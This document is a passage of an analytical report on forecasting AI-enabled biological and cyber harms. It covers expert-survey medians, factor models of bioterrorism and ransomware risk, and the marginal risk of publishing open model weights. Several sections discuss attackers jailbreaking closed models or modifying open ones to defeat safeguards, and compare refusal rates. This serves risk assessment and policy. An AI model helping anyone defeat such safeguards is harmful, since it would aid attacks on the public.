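The published chart of the medians can make the experts seem to agree more than they did. It shows a 95% confidence interval around each median, which indicates how much the median might have changed if the institute had drawn a different 46 people from the same population. A standard method for 46 answers is to sort them and take the range from about the 17th to the 30th. The 16 lowest and 16 highest answers could be far more extreme without widening that interval. For 22 superforecasters, the corresponding range runs from about the 7th answer to the 16th. The calculation assumes random sampling, so the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the institute recruited unusually worried people.

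An interquartile range gives a better idea of disagreement. A later Forecasting Research Institute survey, conducted for a laboratory trial, again had a median of 0.3%, with an interquartile range of 0.005% (1 in 20,000) to 1%. The two surveys had different panels and slightly different questions, so the 2025 experts' answers may have been spread more widely or more narrowly.

### A milestone that arrived years early

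Respondents also forecast when AI would reach the capabilities in the scenarios. Most of the experts expected this between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent thought no model would match the top team on the VCT until after 2030. By April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team. The institute established this with SecureBio and thinks AI had probably reached the threshold on long-form questions too. According to TIME, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, was testing models on virology troubleshooting during the survey, but the forecasters did not know this.

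The median forecast was more than five years too late. The institute takes this as a sign that experts underestimate current AI. That is probably right, but the threshold also depended on how well the teams of virologists did, and Williams and colleagues ran the study comparing them with the models only after collecting the forecasts. Respondents therefore had to guess both the models' score and the virologists'. Someone who judged the models correctly but overestimated the virologists would also have given a date that was too late.

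The error matters for the risk estimates because the baseline includes each respondent's expectations about AI. Suppose someone had given a 10% chance that a model would match the top team by early 2026, and put the epidemic risk at 1.5% if it did and 0.17% if it didn't. Their baseline would be

0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% ≈ 0.3%

Their 0.3% baseline was too low by their own reasoning. It would have been about 0.8% if they had given a match a 50% chance and kept the other two numbers the same.

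Forecasters who had known how soon a model would pass the test might also have estimated the risk after a pass at less than 1.5%. If AI can pass sooner than expected, the test may be a weaker measure than expected of what AI can do in practice.

### Why the rise to 1.5% is not the harm caused by one capability

A conditional forecast gives the probability of a harm if an event happens, while a causal estimate gives the change in that probability if somebody brought the event about and left everything else as it was. Statisticians write P(harm | event) for the probability after learning of the event, and P(harm | do(event)) for the probability after making it happen. The two can differ greatly when the event and the harm share a cause. For example, a worsening pandemic can lead to both a mask mandate and more covid-19 deaths.

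In the survey, the pace of AI progress could be the shared cause. The Forecasting Research Institute memo's chart shows the risk in 2028 if AI reached each capability in the first quarter of 2026. Most respondents expected a match on the VCT only after 2030, so they had to imagine AI more than four years ahead of their expectations. They would probably then also expect much stronger models by 2028, with many abilities that the test does not cover.

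An invented example shows how much this could matter. A forecaster thinks that AI progress will be either fast or slow, and that the risk of an epidemic depends only on which it is:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is how AI develops | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that a model matches the top team by early 2026 | 84% | 4% |
| Risk of the epidemic in 2028, with or without a match | 2.1% | 0.1% |

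The baseline risk is 0.1 × 2.1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.3%. The overall chance of a match is 0.1 × 84% + 0.9 × 4% = 12%, and 8.4 percentage points of that come from fast progress. If the forecaster learns of a match, the chance of fast progress rises from 10% to 8.4/12, or 70%. The conditional forecast is 0.7 × 2.1% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 1.5%.

This forecaster gives the survey's two medians while believing that skill at virology troubleshooting adds nothing to the risk. Few of the real respondents can have believed that, since the laboratory difficulties that the test covers are one of the main obstacles to an attack. But we cannot tell from the two medians alone how much of the rise the respondents attributed to the skill.

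A high VCT score is still partly relevant to a decision about releasing a model's weights, because the model probably has other useful abilities that anyone who downloads it would also get. In their work on cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues similarly encourage experts to infer what else a model could do from the difficulty of the benchmark tasks it can solve. However, rival companies would continue to make progress whether or not this developer published its weights. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% reflects both the model's own abilities and that wider progress, so it would probably overstate what withholding one model could prevent.

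Asking for more conditional forecasts can bring a survey closer to a causal estimate. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports a suggestion from forecasting researchers to add the other relevant variables to the question and change only the one of interest. The forecaster in the example would give 2.1% for fast progress with a match and 2.1% for fast progress without one, which would show that the match itself made no difference. Ten yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but a survey could include the one or two that matter most. In the 2025 survey, asking respondents to hold general AI progress fixed would have helped a great deal.

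The 0.3% figure was a forecast for 2028 that already allowed for some chance that AI would improve. The factor of five therefore compares the risk in one hypothetical 2028 with respondents' average expectation for that year, not the world before and after o3 or a world with AI and one without. News coverage nonetheless presented the result as causal. TIME's headline was "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict", and the article said the risk might be five times what it had been a year earlier.

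An estimate of 1.5% would be right for someone who learned only that o3 had matched the virologists. By then, respondents could also see what else AI could and could not do, and whether anyone seemed to be misusing it, so their estimate should not necessarily have risen to 1.5%. In the invented example, a forecaster who learned of the match but saw that progress was otherwise slow should have lowered the estimate to 0.1%. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had said they would. Its later survey for the laboratory trial is only an indirect check because the panel was different, but that survey's 0.3% median came after o3's result was public.

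### What the safeguards were expected to do

For the questions about safeguards, respondents assumed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, then estimated the risk with protective measures in place. One measure applied to AI companies. Under the other, major economies would require makers of custom DNA and other nucleic acids to check their customers and screen orders for suspicious requests. When the survey came out in 2025, American law did not require such screening.

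If half of non-experts could make the virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% without the measures and 0.4% with both. Together, the measures cut the estimated risk by about two thirds and removed nearly nine tenths of the increase over the baseline. They also brought the risk close to the baseline in the scenario where 10% of non-experts could make the virus.

In its list of key findings, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the measure for AI companies only as protection against jailbreaking, which means getting round a model's safeguards with specially written prompts. Its fuller description adds a legal requirement that frontier models be proprietary, with closed weights. The 0.4% figure therefore appears to assume that nobody can download such models, and it doesn't show how much of the fall depends on that.

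The safeguard forecasts are probably closer to causal estimates than the VCT forecast is. Respondents had already assumed a high level of AI capability, so adding a safeguard gave them little reason to change their views about AI progress. They could still have inferred from compulsory screening that governments take biosecurity seriously in general, which would lower the risk for other reasons, or that governments were reacting to an attack or a near miss, which would suggest that the danger is greater. Respondents may also have assumed that the measures would work as intended. A screening law that one large country enforced badly would presumably reduce the risk less.

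### Anchoring and the length of the survey

Anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just given, could have affected the survey's results. According to TIME, forecasters gave a baseline first and then said how much the risk would increase. Someone who started at 0.3% might consider 1.5% a very large change, while someone who saw the virology scenario first might have given 5% or 0.05%. The factor of five is therefore probably more informative than the 1.5% itself, because each conditional forecast depended on the forecaster's baseline.

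The wording could also push respondents towards saying that AI changes the risk. When a biosecurity survey describes an AI capability and asks how it would change the risk, respondents can guess that the organisers think it matters. Even among respondents who doubted that test scores had much to do with epidemics, few would want to answer "not at all" thirteen times.

Anchoring might also help explain why the estimate with safeguards was so close to the baseline. Screening DNA orders would hinder attackers whether or not they use AI, so the two measures together could reduce the risk to less than 0.3%. Respondents who remembered the baseline may have stopped lowering their estimate as they neared it. Or they may simply have judged that the measures would leave the risk slightly above the baseline.

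Each respondent forecast the same small probability 14 times, once for the baseline and once for each of 13 capability scenarios, and also answered questions about dates and safeguards. Most people cannot think afresh that many times about the steps from a benchmark result to an epidemic. After a while it is easier to pick a multiplier and apply it repeatedly, which would produce the similar medians that the survey found for quite different capabilities. However, asking everyone every question shows how each person's forecast changes between scenarios, so differences between people don't distort the comparison.

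The institute could test for these effects fairly easily in a repeat survey by giving each respondent three or four randomly chosen scenarios and asking half of the panel for a conditional forecast before the baseline. If respondents who saw the virology scenario first gave much the same answers as those who saw it last, anchoring would be a minor worry. With only 46 experts, though, each group would be small and the comparison noisy, so the institute would need a larger panel.

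Each forecast also covered the whole chain of events in one number, which doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Of two experts who both answered 1.5%, one might have expected more people to attempt an attack because AI made it look feasible, while the other expected the same number of attempts but a higher rate of success. These experts would favour different safeguards and would change their minds in response to different evidence.

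## Risk models built from expert estimates

Researchers can split a harm into factors instead of asking experts for one overall probability. They estimate each factor, such as how many people could cause the harm or what share of them would try, and multiply the estimates. The expression N × a × s × h for expected harmful events is a simple model of this kind. Readers can see which factors two experts disagree about, and they can replace a number they doubt and recalculate the total.

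Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure from the chances of smaller failures. They could list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do the same for general-purpose AI systems, so anyone modelling their risks has to choose which scenarios to include.

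### Six factors for a biological attack

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built such a model for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. The model covers attacks by one person or a very small group and counts only epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people. The 2025 survey, which Righetti co-wrote, covered human-caused epidemics from any source that kill at least 100,000 people, so its results are not directly comparable with the model's.

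The model has six factors:

- people: how many have the relevant education and enough money
- ability: the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
- operational success: the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory
- attempts: the share who would try in a given year
- spread: the chance that a release goes on to kill at least 10,000 people
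- deaths: the number killed if it does

Multiplying the first five gives the annual chance of an epidemic, and the sixth turns that chance into expected deaths. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else. The next table gives the central values for today's baseline and for a scenario with more capable AI.

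| Factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Ability, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ability, AI scenario | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success, both cases | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year, baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per million people a year, AI scenario | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

At baseline, 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 gives about 20,100 capable PhDs. At 0.3 attempts per million people, they would make 0.0060 attacks a year. The same steps give 0.0016 for science graduates and 0.0005 for others, bringing the total to 0.0081, or one attack every 123 years. Righetti puts the chance of spread at 20%, so the chance of an epidemic is 0.16% a year. The AI scenario gives 0.057 attacks a year and a 1.14% annual chance of an epidemic. The published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, come from a simulation,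 so small differences are expected.

This calculation treats the operational row as the share who succeed, although the results tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". That label must be wrong, because an earlier table in the same report calls these figures success rates, and reading them as the share stopped would raise the AI scenario to 2.7%. That reading would barely change the baseline chance, giving 0.18%, but it would also give about 306,000 capable people at baseline, when the published number is 89,000. The report also gives inconsistent rates for the two less trained groups, with 26% in the main tables, 33% in the executive summary and 50% in the text. Using 26% comes closest to the published total, while 50% would give about 2.0%.

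The evidence for the factors is very uneven. Education statistics support the estimate of the number of people fairly well, but Righetti had to rely on loose comparisons for the rate of attempts. Counting past plotters who might have chosen this kind of attack gave about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, and a comparison with assassination attempts on US presidents gave about 0.1. Answers in the 2025 survey ranged from 0.01 to 100. Righetti treated them as an upper bound because some were so high that the respondents may have misread the question. The model uses 0.03, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3.

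### What drives the AI scenario

The scenario starts from two imagined test results and assumes no added safeguards. A trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus, and a panel of judges finds that AI helps people write satisfactory attack plans.

Righetti then changes several inputs that neither test would measure. The ability of biology PhDs doubles, on the assumption that AI would help them too, and the third group's ability rises tenfold. Attempt rates double among science graduates and others, because people who think they are more likely to succeed may be more willing to try. Operational success stays the same because Righetti assumes that the people who now reach that stage would be less able on average, which roughly cancels the benefit of help with planning.

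Changing these assumptions separately shows how much each one matters. The figures below use the central values above.

| Change from the baseline | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Attempt rates rise, ability stays the same | 0.20% |
| Ability rises for science graduates only | 0.47% |
| Ability rises for all three groups | 0.69% |
| Ability and attempt rates both rise | 1.14% |

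The trial result alone would roughly triple the risk, to 0.47%. The rest of the rise comes from assumptions about other people's abilities and about motivation to make an attempt. The assumption about motivation raises the estimate from about 0.7% to 1.1%. It is plausible, but no trial could test it.

The higher attempt rate matters much more once ability has risen. On its own, it adds only 0.04 percentage points, because few of the extra people who try would be capable. After the rise in ability, it adds 0.45 points. Righetti finds the same pattern with larger changes. The median stays below 10,000 deaths a year if only science graduates' ability rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises, to one per million. If both rise, the median exceeds 100,000.

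Biology PhDs account for about three quarters of expected attacks at baseline but only a fifth in the AI scenario, where science graduates account for 60%. A safeguard aimed at specialists would therefore miss most of the risk added in the AI scenario, even though it would address most of the baseline risk.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Central values don't show how uncertain each factor is. A Monte Carlo simulation carries that uncertainty through to the result. It repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and records the answer. Righetti repeated this 100,000 times. The middle 90% of results ranged from 0.02% to 1.4% a year at baseline, and from 0.15% to 12.75% in the AI scenario.

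The two estimates share much of their uncertainty. If twice as many people as expected would attempt an attack today, the AI scenario is probably worse than expected too. The ratio between the estimates is therefore less uncertain than either estimate, and the overlap between their ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

Righetti's main estimates, 2,000 deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 in the AI scenario, are medians of the simulated results. The means, which matter more for a decision about harm, are much larger because a small share of the simulations give very high death tolls. If the results are roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the published ranges imply means of about 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths between the medians at about $100 billion a year. At the same value per life, the difference between the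 means would be more than $400 billion a year.

A simulation can also show which measurements would help most. Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance of an attack by biology PhDs is 0.02% to 6%, a 300-fold range. If the factors are independent and roughly lognormal, a perfect trial that established exactly what share of them could make a virus would narrow this only to about 190-fold. Knowing the attempt rate exactly would narrow it to about 30-fold, but researchers have no way to get that knowledge. Government agencies may be able to narrow the range somewhat, because they know of plots that never became public.

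### The review by 11 outsiders

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review the model in March and April 2025. The experts received $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each, and they were advised to spend about five hours on the review. Righetti chose experts whose published work showed differing views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their answers in the 2025 survey.

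Reviewers read a draft that explained Righetti's reasoning, then gave a low and a high value for every factor, group and scenario. An online version of the model calculated the result their numbers implied, and they could accept it or give a different final estimate. They could revise again after seeing a summary of the other reviewers' answers and reasons.

| | Righetti | Median of the six experts |
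|---|---|---|
| Capable people, baseline | 89,000 | 75,000 |
| Capable people, AI scenario | 981,000 | 350,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, baseline | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, AI scenario | 1.05% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected deaths per year, AI scenario | 14,000 | 7,000 |

Across all 11 reviewers, the median chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and median expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Answers varied widely, and for some factors two reviewers gave 90% ranges that did not overlap.

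The experts were less certain about later steps in the chain. At baseline, their median range for the number of capable people was 20,000 to 238,000, a factor of about 12. The range for the chance of an epidemic was 0.01% to 1%, a factor of 100, and the range for expected deaths was 58 to 237,000, a factor of about 4,000.

The similar medians are weak evidence that Righetti's estimates are right. The reviewers read Righetti's case before giving their own numbers, and the final report took account of some of their comments, so each side could have moved the other's estimates closer to its own. Righetti acknowledges that informing reviewers can also anchor them. All five superforecasters had also taken part in the survey that Righetti used as a source for several factors. The differences are more informative, because even after reading Righetti's argument, the median expert thought the AI scenario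 would triple the chance of an epidemic, while Righetti estimated a sevenfold increase.

### Linking risk to test scores

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a method that asks experts how each factor would change as AI models solve harder benchmark tasks, rather than relying on one imagined scenario. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

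Each cyber model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage in dollars from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step. The team first uses incident data and case studies to estimate these values for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, and a specialist checks the numbers. To test this check, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one specialist, who objected to all three.

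The team then picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark such as Cybench, which has 40 security puzzles, or BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. For each task, experts estimate the factor assuming that the task is the hardest one an AI model can solve. Their answers form a scale, so when a new model comes out, researchers can test it and estimate its risk from its place on the scale without running another survey. However, the scale cannot distinguish between models that can all solve the hardest task.

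Collecting the estimates takes a lot of work. For the ten factors in the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert had to give 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, then do a second round after a group discussion. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for this Delphi study, and the nine who accepted covered only the ransomware model. The estimates for the other eight risk models came from simulated experts, AI models prompted to answer as specialists.

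With the best AI systems of autumn 2025, estimated risk was above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine models. It was much higher still with an AI system that could solve every benchmark task. All four kinds of factor contributed to the increase, and neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more from AI.

The team modelled only attacks where it expected AI to make an appreciable difference, so the seven out of nine is not a rate for cyberattacks in general. The size of the increase is also uncertain. Ransomware was the only model with estimates from both human and simulated experts, and the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates. If the same gap exists for the other eight models, they show a smaller increase than they would have with human experts' estimates.

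The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Some answers suggest fatigue or confusion. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

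These risk models assume that attackers have full use of an AI system's abilities, either because they have bypassed a closed model's safeguards or modified an open-weight model. They estimate how much more risk attackers pose with AI than without it, which is not the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights.

### Narrow questions and compounding errors

The main argument for splitting up a forecast is that each question can go to the people who know most about it, such as virologists for ability and terrorism researchers for attempts. Neither project took full advantage of this. Righetti's reviewers estimated every factor, and SaferAI kept the same nine experts for the whole ransomware model because estimating one factor can help with another. A separate panel for each factor would use specialists better, but someone would have to make sure the panels all had the same kind of attack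 in mind.

Multiplying estimates compounds their errors. If experts overestimate each of six inputs by 50%, the result is more than 11 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, so if each of the six estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of about 15. But if all six are three times too high, perhaps because the experts share an exaggerated idea of what AI can do, the product is 729 times too high.

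The factors may also be linked. Suppose that 10% of a group are very able and pass each of two stages half the time, while everyone else passes each stage 1% of the time. The average pass rate is 5.9% per stage, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.35%. But about 2.5% of the group would pass both stages, about seven times as many, because the same able people tend to pass both. Several of Righetti's reviewers raised this problem, and Righetti responded by estimating operational success only among people who would already have succeeded in the laboratory.

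SaferAI similarly asks experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. Its simulation also draws all the factors from one expert at a time, so a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. The experts consider whether better AI would attract more attackers, but the model doesn't directly link the number of attackers to the chance of success. In Righetti's model, such a link accounts for the difference between 0.7% and 1.1%.

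The more factors a risk model includes, the harder it is to track how they are related. Jackson and colleagues note that going from five factors to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45. Most current risk models assume that their factors are independent, which the workshop paper calls "rarely justified". AI abilities tend to improve together, so an AI model that helps with one step of an attack probably helps with others.

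A more detailed model can also leave out ways an attack could succeed. An expert estimating whether a skilled group would break into a company can draw on how often such groups have succeeded by any route, but estimates for a list of specific steps leave out every route not on the list. SaferAI's models count those routes as zero. Experts may also have different routes in mind, so that their combined estimates don't match any attack that could actually happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step when there is good data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

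This rule also seems sensible for biological risk. Separating ability from attempts is worthwhile because trials can partly measure ability but cannot measure attempts. Dividing attempts into five psychological stages would produce more estimates with no additional evidence to support them.

Splitting an estimate into parts also allows partial checks. One SaferAI model predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per attacker will rise enough for security companies to notice. If the rise does not appear, the estimate was probably wrong. The check is imperfect because AI and defences keep changing while the data come in. Biological attacks are too rare for a similar test, though researchers can check a model's estimate of ability against a laboratory trial.

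## Estimating the difference that open weights make

Most forecasts of AI-assisted harm, including those from the 2025 survey, Righetti and SaferAI, concern what AI can do, regardless of who controls it. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know the marginal risk of the release, which is the probability of harm if the weights are public minus the probability if they are not.

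If a developer withholds a model's weights, customers can usually still use the model through the developer's website, and some will get round its safeguards. Thieves may copy the weights, and other developers' open models remain available. All of this adds to the risk that exists without a release, so it lowers the marginal risk of releasing the weights.

### From capability to release

A panel could build the estimate from seven quantities. The values here are invented.

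| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Annual chance of the harm with existing open models and ordinary tools | 0.30% |
| Annual chance if every attacker had full use of the new model | 0.60% |
| Share of attackers who would get full use if the weights were public | 80% |
| Share who would get full use by defeating the closed model's safeguards | 20% |
| Chance that thieves take the weights and post them online | 10% |
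| Cut in the risk from defenders' use of the open model | 5% |
| Time until another developer publishes an equally capable model | 6 months |

If the developer withholds the weights, the share of attackers with full use is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%, and the risk is 0.30% + 0.26 × 0.30% = 0.378% a year. If the developer publishes them, the risk is 0.30% + 0.8 × 0.30% = 0.54%, which defenders reduce to 0.513%. The release therefore adds 0.135 percentage points a year, or about 0.07 points in total, because a rival catches up after six months. A forecast based on capability alone would have given a rise of 0.30 points a year, with no end date.

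Changing one value at a time shows what the answer depends on.

| Change | Risk with weights public | Risk with weights withheld | Added by release, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.513% | 0.378% | 0.135 points |
| Defenders gain nothing | 0.540% | 0.378% | 0.162 points |
| 5% of attackers defeat the closed safeguards | 0.513% | 0.338% | 0.176 points |
| 70% of attackers defeat them | 0.513% | 0.513% | 0 |
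| Only 40% of attackers would get full use of public weights | 0.399% | 0.366% | 0.033 points |

If safeguards are very leaky, publishing the weights adds no risk, because most attackers can already use the model. Defenders could also cancel the added risk, but with the original safeguards they would have to cut total risk by 30% to do so.

The calculation treats all attackers as equally capable. If the most capable attackers are the best at defeating safeguards, withholding the weights protects less than the 26% figure suggests. However, withholding may be worth more than a six-month delay suggests, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare. A law that stopped every developer from publishing would also create a longer delay than one company's decision to withhold, because no rival could publish an equivalent model.

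### The combined measures in the 2025 survey

The 2025 survey came closest to asking about open weights. In its influenza scenario, the experts' forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with a combination of DNA screening and measures for AI companies. According to the body of the Forecasting Research Institute memo, the company measures included keeping weights closed. The study's abstract calls them only "LLM safeguards", so someone who read just the abstract could wrongly conclude that experts thought jailbreak protection and screening would be enough even with open models in circulation.

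It is unclear how much of the fall comes from closing the weights, and there may not even be a single answer. Closing the weights does little if anyone can jailbreak the hosted model, and strong safeguards on hosted models do little if attackers can download an equally good one. These invented risks, before any DNA screening, show the problem:

| | Weak safeguards on closed models | Strong safeguards on closed models |
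|---|---|---|
| Open frontier models allowed | 1.25% | 1.15% |
| All frontier models closed | 1.20% | 0.70% |

In this example, requiring closed weights cuts the risk by 0.05 percentage points with weak safeguards and by 0.45 points with strong ones. If screening then reduced the risk from 0.70% to 0.4%, the result would match the survey's two published medians, but so would many other sets of numbers. Asking about all four combinations, each with and without screening, would take eight forecasts, fewer than the 13 capability scenarios that respondents faced.

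Those eight forecasts would still concern a law covering all frontier models. For a single release, a panel could forecast the harm twice, once assuming that a named developer publishes a named model's weights tomorrow, and once assuming that it keeps them private but continues to offer the model as a service. The question should also list the open models that already exist. In the 2025 survey, respondents had to assume that AI had already enabled many non-experts, and if an open model had done so, a later law could not recall it.

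Neither the 2025 survey's summaries nor the models by Righetti and SaferAI give a separate figure for open release. The later LEAP forecasts don't isolate it either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports the panel's ninth wave from May and June 2026, compares slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. Under rapid progress, models could be mostly open or mostly closed. For now, estimating what openness adds requires combining evidence on the separate quantities.

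### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models roughly indicates how long a leading developer can delay public access by withholding its weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Its research page, *Open-weight models*, also lists an earlier estimate of three months and a separate estimate for cyber skills.

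Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. UK AISI published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model comparable to closed models released about six months earlier on overall ability and about four months earlier on cyber.

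| Source and date | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's higher figure in October doesn't show that the gap widened again, because Epoch AI used different tests. None of these figures measures the biological skills relevant to an attack, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

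Public benchmarks may also overstate open models' capabilities, because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by roughly 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

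When the frontier jumps, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. On a test of building software exploits, GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible goals, compared with 57% for Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview, which was only two months older. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found Kimi K3, a model due for open release in July 2026, significantly less capable than the newest frontier models. UK AISI says the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will make the same jump as Mythos Preview.

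When a company already leads in open models, the difference its release makes depends more on its lead over the next-best open model than on its lag behind closed ones. On UK AISI's narrower cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, while the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5. Anthropic released those two closed models about ten weeks apart. By this crude measure, Z.ai's release advanced the open-weight frontier by about ten weeks of closed-model progress. If OpenAI or Anthropic had released the weights of its best model instead, the advance would have been much larger.

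### Whether rivals will stay free to publish

The lag indicates how long a delay might last, but only if other developers keep releasing open models. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Government restrictions could prevent such releases, and LEAP's ninth wave included a question about how soon restrictions might come.

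Experts and superforecasters estimated when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. Forecasters who expected early action pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back a Mythos model and to EU powers due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected later action thought that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether anyone may publish it.

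On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as a restriction on release because both models had already been released. That distinction is especially important for open weights, because a government cannot recall them after release.

The LEAP question covers any AI system, so a restriction on a closed model would count even if open releases continued. That is a realistic possibility because the White House's new voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The 50% is also a forecast of what governments will do, and they might act on an exaggerated danger or fail to act on a real one. A panel estimating marginal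 risk would need a narrower forecast of whether developers able to match the model would be allowed to publish their own models, and whether they would choose to.

### Attackers, safeguards and defenders

Whether misusers choose open or closed models seems to depend on the harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. But Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using mostly closed AI to plan attacks. Neither case is much evidence of what someone planning a biological attack would choose, since that person would need more technical help and have a stronger reason to avoid a company that can see their questions.

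Counting who uses open models today would not be enough to determine how much difference open weights make. Some of those people would switch to closed models if they had to, so the open release did not make their misuse possible. Other people use closed models now but would switch to open ones if the safeguards on closed models improved. Price could also affect the choice. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who makes thousands of attempts might choose a cheaper, weaker model, while someone who needs one difficult answer would probably not.

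The evidence on how safeguards compare is better, though it doesn't show what share of attackers would defeat them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the closed US models it tested. GLM-5.2 also refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. These tests used ordinary requests and publicly known jailbreaks, so a patient attacker might do better against the closed models. The biological test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. Refusal rates also don't measure whether the company's ability to monitor requests deters attackers.

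Defenders' gains are probably easiest to see in cybersecurity. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. UK AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as useful to defenders, since those with access to the best closed models have a few months to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

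Both arguments can be right, because publishing gives more defenders access while withholding gives the best-equipped ones a head start. The estimate should count only what defenders gain beyond what closed models already offer them. A hospital that can't send its data to an outside company may gain a lot from a model it can run itself, while a large bank with access to every hosted model may gain little. The balance looks less favourable for biological attacks, since open models could speed up some vaccine research, but defenders would still need clinical trials and factories.

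### Testing the version an attacker would have

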